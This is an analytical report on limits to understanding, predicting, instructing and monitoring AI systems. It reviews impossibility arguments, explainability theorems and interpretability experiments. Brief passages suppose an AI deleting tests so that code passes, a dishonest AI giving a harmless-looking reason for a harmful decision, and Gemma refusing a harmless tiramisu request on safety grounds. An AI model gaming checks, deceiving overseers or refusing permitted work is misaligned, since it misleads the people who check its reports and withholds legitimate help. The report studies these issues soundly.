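# Limits on understanding, predicting, instructing and monitoring advanced AI systems

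## Four aims and four kinds of limit

AI safety is the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Four of its aims are to understand an advanced AI system, predict what it will do, tell it exactly what people want, and monitor it while it develops. Some researchers argue that people can never fully achieve any of these aims. Others treat them as difficult, unfinished work. Judging between these views requires knowing how developers make the systems, what each aim involves, and what kind of impossibility each argument is meant to establish.

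### How developers make a large model

In this report, a model is a trained neural network, which is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model takes in text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

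The weights start out as random numbers. During pre-training, a program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the actual next token. The error on that token is −log *p* (the natural logarithm), which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the error, makes those changes and repeats the process with more text. After trillions of tokens, the network is good at continuing almost any kind of text.

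That does not yet make it a useful assistant, so developers train it further, often on sample conversations and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a human rater, another model or an automatic check (such as whether code runs) scores the attempt. The training program then shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The whole process, from the random start to the finished model, is called a training run. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

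Developers write the training program and choose the text and the scoring, but nobody writes down what the model should do in a particular situation. The resulting behaviour is encoded in the weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, contrasted this with the expert systems of earlier decades. Engineers built those systems by hand from specialists' knowledge, often as decision trees, and both developers and users could follow them. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), Yampolskiy wrote that for neural networks, experiment has at least partly replaced design, since developers train a network and then test it to discover what it can do.

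### Understanding, predicting, instructing, monitoring

Understanding a model means being able to explain its behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Research with this goal is called interpretability. Interpretability researchers use the term "circuit" for a part of a network that they claim carries out a particular behaviour.

Predicting a model means stating beforehand what it will do. A prediction can be about a capability, which is what the model can do when someone prompts it well or trains it further, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. For example, a model may be able to write a computer virus but rarely do so.

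Instructing without ambiguity means giving an instruction that has exactly one meaning. A clear instruction can still fail if it is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the speaker cares about. For example, "Make the program pass its tests" is clear, but an AI system could satisfy it by deleting the tests.

Monitoring, finally, means foreseeing or detecting new capabilities or unsafe behaviour while the training run is still going on.

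A family with a puppy runs into all four limits. They can predict that the dog will be at the front door a few minutes before the children come home from school, without knowing whether it responds to the sound of the bus, the light or its own hunger. They understand quite well why it chases squirrels, but can't tell whether it will bolt on tomorrow's walk. "Down" is ambiguous in many households, because one parent means "lie on the floor" and the other means "get off the sofa". A whistle that only ever means "come here" is unambiguous, but a dog that knows what it means may still stay where it is. Suppose the dog then learns to open the kitchen bin. If somebody tests it on closed containers every week, the family finds out within days, though they didn't foresee the skill and perhaps don't know how the dog does it. If nobody does, they find out only when there is rubbish on the carpet, though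 they may see at once how the dog did it.

Arguments about AI sometimes shift from one aim to another. Yampolskiy's 2024 paper defines monitorability as the capacity to "observe, understand, and predict" a model's behaviour in order to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects and to intervene before they occur. On that definition, monitoring fails wherever understanding fails, and the weekly test with closed containers would not count, since it detects the skill only after the dog has it. It is more useful to ask separately about training monitorability, which is how reliably people can foresee or detect new capabilities or unsafe behaviour during a training run. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises the separate question of reasoning monitorability, or how much that text reveals about what the model is doing.

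### What "impossible" can mean

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on two uses of the word "impossible". It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky admitted that he had only ever used the word in the second sense, whereas Yampolskiy set out to supply proofs. A finer classification is possible, and the question of whether a given AI system will ever produce code that damages a computer can illustrate it.

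A question is **undecidable** when no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for all programs. If one could, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would then run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever". Given its own text, D would do the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the procedure would be wrong about D. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. It follows that nobody can write a checker that takes any program and reports, without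 error, whether it will ever output damaging code. The theorem doesn't rule out checking particular programs. Anyone can verify that a program which prints one line and stops is harmless, and people who need guarantees can use only the kinds of program they know how to check.

An **intractable** question is one that a procedure could answer, but only with an amount of computation that grows too fast with the size of the problem. A trained model is a much narrower case than "any program whatever". Its weights are fixed, and if its prompts and replies have a maximum length, the number of possible cases is finite, so in principle someone could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different twenty-token prompts, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This makes trying every prompt hopeless, but it doesn't prove that a question about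 the model is intractable, because a cleverer method might exist. Proofs that none does usually rely on assumptions in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Even where such a proof exists, checking a sample of prompts may take little computation and be good enough.

**Not identifiable.** An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the rules of the method allow only that one. If the model does write harmful code and researchers want to know why, the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. For example, a sealed calculator that turns 3 into 6 and 5 into 10 might be doubling its input or adding the input to itself, and testing more inputs won't show which. More computing power wouldn't help, but opening the case might.

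**Not yet achieved.** Much of what people call impossible just hasn't been done yet. If no laboratory has a test that reliably finds every dangerous habit of a model before release, that limit will last only until someone develops one. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, compared hasty declarations that safe AI is impossible with the claims that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine or fly to the Moon. A claim of impossibility covers every approach that anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it.

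A claim may also concern either the worst case or the systems that developers actually build. A worst-case claim covers every system or input of a given kind. Yampolskiy deliberately chose the worst case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that keeps improving itself. He follows complexity theory and cryptography, where the worst case sets a lower bound on the resources that a full solution needs. He adds that whoever can control the hardest system can control the easier ones, and that technology will eventually produce the hardest one. But if nobody can control the hardest system imaginable, it doesn't follow that nobody can control the models in training now. Yampolskiy leaves the average and easy cases to future work, though he grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, explainable and safe.

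Yampolskiy answered a more pointed form of the objection in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). He illustrated Rice's theorem with a superintelligent program that aliens beam to Earth, and said nobody could tell from the code whether it was friendly. He acknowledged that critics reply that people design their own AI systems and so never have to judge arbitrary code. His answer was that in many ways they do receive arbitrary code, since perhaps one project in ten has a safety team and the rest hand over whatever they have developed. This seems to confuse two senses of "arbitrary". The theorem is about a checker that has to handle every possible program. A careless project still delivers one particular program, and carelessness does not make that program undecidable, although it may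 well make it hard to check. Yampolskiy's stronger reply was that control needs many abilities at once, including agreement on what people want, and that each of the fields that study those abilities has its own impossibility results.

### Where the agenda came from

Yampolskiy explained his motive in the same interview. Computer scientists traditionally ask whether a problem is solvable before working on it, but in AI safety he saw a hundred proposals for solving small parts of a problem that nobody had shown to be solvable. That is a fair description of the field, though the lack of a proof that the problem can be solved is not evidence that it cannot.

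In May 2019, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argued that people cannot exactly predict the actions of a system smarter than they are. The paper on unexplainability and incomprehensibility came three weeks later. The long paper on controllability appeared in 2020, and its journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), kept the conclusion that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems* (Howe and Yampolskiy, 2021) extended the argument to language. The paper on monitoring came last, in January 2024.

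Nearly all of these claims set a standard of perfection, such as "100% accurate" explanations, precise and consistent predictions, or full control. Yampolskiy acknowledges that his result on prediction does not rule out statistical forecasts that do better than chance. Someone who needs a forecast that is right nine times in ten can therefore accept his whole argument and still pursue one. He defends the high standard on the grounds that some failures would be final, and holds that partial safety is no safety when humanity's survival is at stake. The strength of this defence depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and an impossibility proof establishes neither.

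By 2025 the agenda had a name, Limits to Control, and a small community. The EA Forum's *Limits to Control*, a topic entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a field that looks for "fundamental" limits on controlling fully autonomous AI, for models of the threats that escape such control, and for theorems that long-term AI safety is impossible. A fundamental limit is an absolute one that comes from the physics or information signalling of the system itself rather than from practical obstacles. "Long-term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. These claims go much further than saying that today's tools fall short, and the entry presents them as things to discover and verify.

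Researchers were due to meet at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June 2025 for Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, with Yampolskiy, Anders Sandberg and Forrest Landry among the expected participants. The announcement contains a programme but no findings. It does show some doubt among the participants, since Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits to control had the subtitle "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

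### A survey of impossibility results, and its verdicts

The most useful guide to the strength of these arguments is *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey from inside the agenda that Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy released in September 2021. It sorts impossibility theorems by the five mechanisms that make them work: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability.

Three of the five correspond roughly to kinds of limit already described. Turing's proof is a deduction that derives a contradiction from the assumption that a procedure exists. Indistinguishability is the problem with the sealed calculator, where two different situations look the same to the observer. A problem is intractable when solving it would take too much time or computing power. Induction usually means inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones, and no amount of past data guarantees that inference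 without some assumption about how the new cases resemble the old. Trade-offs arise when several requirements can each be met, but not all together. For example, when voters rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Such impossibilities are rigorous, but people can still choose which requirement to relax.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also recorded how well each result had been established. They judged the claims about understanding, prediction and instruction to be less firmly established than the titles of the original papers suggest.

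| Claim | Content | Verdict of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplainability | For certain decisions of an AI system, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible (Yampolskiy) | Not proven |
| Incomprehensibility | For certain decisions, no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation (Yampolskiy) | Not proven |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals (Yampolskiy) | Proven, but not rigorously |
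| Impossibility of unambiguous communication | In an endless series of utterances in natural language, ambiguity is certain to occur (Howe and Yampolskiy) | Proven under strict assumptions |

Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote all the papers in the table, so he had reason to rate them generously, which makes the two "not proven" entries hard to dismiss. A mathematician would call a result that is "proven, but not rigorously" an argument, and its premises need checking one at a time. The language result rests on strict assumptions, including a conversation that never ends and some chance of ambiguity at every step. More generally, Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems they collected are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply. They concluded from the deductive results that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of security.

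Later work was not always as cautious. In a paper on monitorability, which appeared too late for the survey to assess, Yampolskiy again listed unpredictability and unexplainability among the "impossibility results in AI safety". He said he could derive the failure of monitoring from them, but offered independent arguments instead. That was prudent, because a derivation would be no stronger than those results.

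### The same questions without the word "impossible"

Most research on the four aims does not claim that they are impossible. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) sets out eighteen challenges and more than two hundred research questions. Several of the challenges bear directly on the four aims. According to the paper, the capabilities of language models are hard to estimate, researchers have not properly characterised how those capabilities change with scale, and tools for explaining a model's behaviour are missing or unfaithful to what the model does. These are limits of the "not yet achieved" kind, and the paper lists things to try for each one.

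*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) does something similar for a single aim. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a network's computations step by step. The open problems include how to divide a network into parts that make sense to study, and how to tell whether an explanation is correct or merely plausible. The paper also discusses how far success would help with the other aims, for instance by letting people predict what a model will do in new situations or monitor its internal activity for signs of danger. Some of these problems may have no solution. If two explanations of a network fit all the evidence a method can gather, more work with that method cannot show which is correct, and what looked like unfinished work is a problem of identifiability.

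## Whether an explanation can be both accurate and comprehensible

Even if researchers could show that one explanation of a model was the correct one, people would still have to understand it, and Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions they never will. In Yampolskiy's terms, unexplainability means that no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation.

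If "comprehensible" means that at least one human can completely understand the explanation, the definitions of unexplainability and incomprehensibility describe the same situation. But Yampolskiy argues for unexplainability mostly from the limits on how far anyone can shorten an exact account of a decision, and for incomprehensibility from the limits of human minds.

### The mortgage decision

Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage lender that uses a neural network to approve or reject loans based on a hundred facts about each applicant. The lender could explain a refusal by printing all hundred facts and all the network's weights. That would be exact, but it would only copy the model, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. The lender could instead name the one or two facts that counted most. The applicant would understand that, but the other facts also contributed, and the top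 two alone might have led to a different decision.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the system adds up points and approves the loan if the total is above zero (a real network combines the facts in more complicated ways). The applicant's income adds 3 points, her existing debt subtracts 2, and the other 98 facts subtract 0.02 each, or 1.96 altogether. The total is −0.96, so the lender refuses. Income and debt alone add up to +1, which would mean approval, so an explanation that mentions only those two facts doesn't account for the refusal.

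The lender could instead tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with half the debt. This is completely accurate, since the total would have been 3 − 1 − 1.96 = 0.04, and it is easy to understand. It doesn't describe the whole model, but she may not need it to.

### The compression argument

To show that the problem is general, Yampolskiy treats explanation as a form of data compression, like making a file smaller with a zip program. His argument has four steps:

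1. The model and its input completely determine each decision.
2. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model, but must keep all the information that is relevant to the decision.
3. Explaining a decision is therefore a case of lossless compression, which means shortening something in such a way that the original can be recovered exactly. A number can encode any combination of model and input, and the task is to shorten that number.
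4. No method can shorten every number without loss, so some decisions have no explanation that is both exact and simpler than the model.

The claim about numbers follows from counting. There are four strings of two bits (00, 01, 10 and 11) but only three shorter strings (0, 1 and the empty string), so at least one of the four can't have a shorter description of its own. In general, there are 2^n strings of n bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−10) = 2^(n−9) − 1 strings of at most n − 10 bits. So fewer than 1 in 2^9 = 512 strings can be shortened by 10 bits or more, whatever method is used, and 10 bits is little more than a single letter of ordinary text.

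The count is correct, but it covers all possible strings, nearly all of which look like random noise, and training doesn't pick a network from them at random. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network's internal activity. A network with that much structure isn't random noise, and the count alone can't show that it has no shorter description.

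AlphaZero also shows that a network can be highly compressible and still very hard to understand. Its weights came from a training program, the rules of chess and a long series of random choices, which a computer can generate from one short starting number. If the computation is exactly repeatable, the program, the rules and the starting number completely describe the network and are far shorter than the weights, but nobody could use them to see why AlphaZero gave up a pawn.

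The argument is probably weakest where it moves from keeping all the *relevant* information to keeping *all* the information. Which information is relevant depends on the question. The applicant who asks what would have changed the decision needs one fact about her debt, and she doesn't need to reconstruct the model from it. Lossless compression would be the right comparison only if she wanted to know what the model would do in every case.

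By Yampolskiy's standard of "100% accurate", hardly any explanation in science would be accurate. Physicists, for example, explain why the pressure in a car tyre rises on a hot day without tracking individual molecules, using an equation that is slightly wrong for every real gas. Yampolskiy would answer that there is "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it", and in safety work he is sometimes right. If a model behaves well except when a rare phrase appears in the prompt, an explanation that holds for 99.99% of prompts may leave out the only thing that matters. An explanation would then have to cover the dangerous behaviour, though not everything else, but people may not know in advance which behaviour is dangerous.

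Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey starts from the idea that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it. Several simpler accounts will fit the same decision, and a person who sees only the decision and the account can't tell which one is true. A dishonest AI system could therefore make a harmful decision and give a harmless-looking reason, and it would do this better the more information it had about the person checking. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, but the worry doesn't depend on one, since people already deceive each other this way in courts and in politics. This is a reason to have someone other than the system produce the explanation. To deceive people, the system would then have to predict what that explainer would find, which would be harder but still possible.

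### Formal versions of the trade-off

More recent work states the conflict between accuracy and simplicity in theorems based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. According to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), any explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must contain some error, and a perfect explanation must be exactly as complex as the model.

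The theorem is true almost by definition. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be a program for the model's behaviour, so it couldn't be shorter than the shortest such program. A shorter explanation's error can still be small, since one that fails on one input in a billion would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also concerns length rather than difficulty. Yampolskiy's own paper quotes a warning from two computer scientists, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

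In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions can't all hold together: the environment is complex, the AI system performs well in it, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour. Because "interpretable" is hard to define mathematically, they replace it with "short", on the grounds that people can read and remember only so much. A short explanation can still be baffling, but the proof requires only that a very long one is beyond a human reader.

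Their result is an inequality. Leaving out some small terms, it is:

length of the explanation + average surprise ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

The surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct output. This is the same kind of error that developers reduce in pre-training, added up over the whole output and measured in bits. A coding argument shows why such an inequality holds. A computer can calculate the model's probabilities from a completely faithful explanation. A standard method can then use those probabilities to record the correct output in about −log₂ *p* bits. The explanation and the record together describe the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description.

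Suppose the shortest description of a typical correct output takes a million bits and the model's average surprise is 200,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least about 800,000 bits, or 100,000 characters of plain text, which fills about 60 pages. A better model has a lower average surprise, so its explanation must be longer.

The inequality is less restrictive than it may seem. Describing an output never takes many more bits than writing it out, so when the inequality is applied to one output at a time, it can't require an explanation much longer than a typical output. That limit may be large for an image, but it is about two pages for a chatbot that writes two-page answers. The required length can grow if the inequality covers a large batch of answers at once. In either case it is only a minimum, and a faithful explanation could be far longer.

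Suzuki and Wang argue that in most applications, developers can't simplify the environment and won't accept a worse model or an unreadable explanation. They conclude that developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Their conclusion is much milder than Yampolskiy's, because it leaves people free to choose what an explanation omits.

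### Explanations as proofs

Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Proofs can be arbitrarily long, and some may be unsurveyable, meaning no person could read and check them from beginning to end. Yampolskiy adds that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into a huge decision tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand. A tree that uses a hundred yes-or-no facts about a borrower could have 2^100 branches, or about 10^30.

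Yampolskiy also appeals to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He reasons that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence need not preserve the meaning of the decisions.

The argument confuses why the model made a decision with why the decision was right. The model reached its output by a finite calculation, and a record of that calculation proves that this input leads to this output. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof, although the record may be far too long to read. It might be impossible to prove that the decision was right, but the model usually reached it without such a proof. A chess program that sacrifices a queen for a long-term advantage is acting on an estimate,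 and an accurate explanation would describe what the estimate depended on.

Length is a more realistic obstacle than unprovability. People can work around it, for example by splitting a proof into parts or having a computer check it. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem although its proof involves more cases than anyone would check by hand. The computer check gives them good reason to believe the theorem, but arguably less insight into why it is true. Brcic and Yampolskiy list unsurveyability as unproven and note that researchers have done little to measure such human limits.

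Yampolskiy also cites as support the comprehensibility theorem of the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth. According to the theorem, no person or AI system can fully comprehend itself, even if it is allowed to make mistakes. As Brcic and Yampolskiy describe it, the theorem uses "comprehend" in a special sense. An agent comprehends a program if it can start from the program's code and produce correct proofs about the program, in particular about whether it will stop.

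Yampolskiy concludes that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself either, but the theorem doesn't support that conclusion. He points out that most people can't say how they recognise a face. But people can explain many of their other decisions, and scientists can study face recognition from outside. Proofs about whether a program will stop also have little to do with what people want to know about a language model, since developers can cap the length of its replies.

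His remaining argument is that a superintelligence would be too far above us. Human short-term memory holds about seven items, and he imagines a machine that holds a trillion. He likens us to a small child who asks where babies come from and is told about a seed and an egg, or about a stork. The seed and egg answer is better, because it is roughly true even though it leaves out nearly everything, and the child can build on it later. Adults also have paper, computers and other people to help them, so short-term memory doesn't set the limit on what they can understand. Experiments can help show how much people can learn from a system that is better than they are.

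### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good test case because programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

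The researchers represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*. They measured its match with the network's internal activity, *z*, by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. To find a concept, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered, then looked for a *v* whose match with *z* was at least as high at every step of the preferred line as in the worse one. Among the lists that qualified, they favoured those with few non-zero numbers.

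This produced many candidate concepts, some of which were familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker checkpoint of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently represent them better than human games did, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

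Each grandmaster then worked on a different set of three or four concepts. The players first tried four puzzles per concept without help. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, with no label or verbal explanation of the concept. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
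|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The last score may be a misprint for 7 of 16, which would fit the gain of 6 percentage points that the paper reports.)

All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much that average might vary by chance. This looks too small, since a direct calculation from the 13 concepts gives at least 0.3. The evidence for a general improvement is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

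The AlphaZero paper describes the study as a proof of concept and mentions another explanation for the gains. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have helped separate this from real learning. The players also saw only concepts that a weaker network had managed to learn, so the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

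One concept involved provoking a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. The researchers tried to put the idea into words but warned that their description might not fully capture it. The player apparently learned to use an idea that nobody could state precisely. This falls well short of completely understanding a fully accurate explanation, so it doesn't refute Yampolskiy's claim, but it is some evidence that people can learn useful things from a superhuman system.

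### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that models have and humans lack, and for human concepts that models misunderstand. They acknowledge that a long enough description in ordinary language might do the same job, but argue that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. People would have the same difficulty if they had to describe a house without the word "house".

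The counting argument still applies when an explanation uses a new word, because someone has to learn what the word means. Most of the effort goes into learning the word, and later explanations can then be short. Chess players, for example, say "fork" instead of describing one piece that attacks two others.

To teach a word to a model, Hewitt and colleagues add a token to its vocabulary and adjust only the list of numbers that represents that token. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. The training data consist of prompts that contain the new word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They tried three words on Gemma, a language model from Google:

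- **Length.** When the prompt asked for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, the ordinary model never complied on the test instructions. With the new word in place of "ensure", many more answers had the right length.
- **Diversity.** The model had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of success was only about 20%. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten. The new word made the guesses much more varied.
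- **The model's own idea of "good".** The researchers trained this word on answers that Gemma itself had scored high or low. Requests for "extremely good" answers then got an average score of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good", the model refused on safety grounds.

People learned about a machine concept only from the last of these, and the finding was modest: Gemma rates effusive answers highly and refusals poorly. The other two are ways of controlling the model.

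In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe what their new words meant. One model, trained on a word for incorrect answers, described it as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model's account of itself may be wrong, so the researchers put the description into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the intended effect on the model's answers.

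This test is useful, but some of the descriptions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. A description made of such words could pass the test and still leave a person with no idea what the concept was.

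## Whether a network's mechanism can be identified, and at what cost

An explanation of how a network computes something can pass a test and still be wrong, because several explanations that contradict each other may pass the same tests. Even when an experiment could tell them apart, researchers may not be able to run it often enough, and there may be too many possible explanations to search through.

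### Two ways to look for a mechanism

A mechanistic explanation must specify what algorithm the network carries out and where in the network each step happens. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for finding both.

Researchers who start with the circuit look for a small part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole when they remove everything else. They then try to work out what each unit in it does. (A unit, or neuron, is one of the numbers that the network calculates on the way from input to output.)

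Researchers who start with the algorithm guess how the network might solve the task, then look inside it for the intermediate results that the guess predicts. Their main tool is the interchange intervention, which replaces some of the network's internal activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researchers guess that it adds the first two first. They run it on 4 + 5 + 6 and copy the activity that supposedly represents 4 + 5. They then run it on 1 + 2 + 3, replacing the activity that supposedly represents 1 + 2 with the copy. If the guess is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange-intervention accuracy. At 100%, the algorithm and the network are perfectly aligned.

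### The XOR network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether either strategy leads to a single answer by training a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and was trained to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

A network could build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The researchers listed 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could carry out.

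The circuit-first approach searched every possible part of the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit that were consistent with the units' activity, 45,543 in all. The algorithm-first approach tested only two of the 56 formulas. Both aligned perfectly with the network, and there were 159 ways to place them in it.

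An invented example shows how one circuit can have so many readings. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and one unit's activity is their sum. To read the unit as a logic gate, we must decide which values count as "on". The unit computes OR if 1 and 2 both count, and AND if only 2 does. Later layers may rule out one reading. But if a second unit signals that both inputs are 1, and a third that both are 0, the right output follows from those two alone. Either reading of the first unit is then consistent with everything the network does.

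The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two slightly different places counts as two explanations. More importantly, two different algorithms each got a perfect score.

As the networks grew from two units per layer to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started with the circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with the algorithm. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search left out the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

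These were toy networks with spare capacity, and larger models may be different. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have less room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three units each, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

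### When the map does the work

In the addition example, researchers have to know which activity holds the sum of the first two numbers. Networks often spread such information over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, a function that translates a layer's activity into the algorithm's variables. They swap a variable's value and use the map in reverse to turn the result back into activity. Most researchers use linear maps, which only form weighted sums of the units' activity, but the theory behind the method doesn't require the map to be linear.

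*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the maps between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm. The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs produce different activity in each layer and that, for every possible output, some activity in the layer produces it. A complicated enough map can then recognise the input from the activity, carry out a step of the algorithm itself, and choose activity that makes the rest of the network give the right answer. Such an alignment doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm, because the map may be doing the computation.

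Their experiments show that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Sutter and colleagues found maps that reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on this task even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In Pythia, a family of open language models, simpler maps were enough as training went on. The complexity of the map therefore seems to indicate something about how much of the computation the network does, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

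Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but researchers may then miss information that the network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks do this. Results from linear maps can still be meaningful despite the theorem, but a perfect score is no evidence about the network until one knows how powerful the map was. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a further weakness of strict alignment, which is that it counts an explanation as either right or wrong, although an explanation can be partly right.

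### Interchangeable neurons in language models

In the preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in language models with up to 1.7 billion weights. The models answered questions that combine two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity when the model had to name only the country. One model then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Such swaps changed the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, whereas swapping 12 random neurons never did.

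Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's preferred answer, so we can't conclude that all 12 represent the country. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 4 of the 13 cases where the model was confident and 13 of the 15 where it was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

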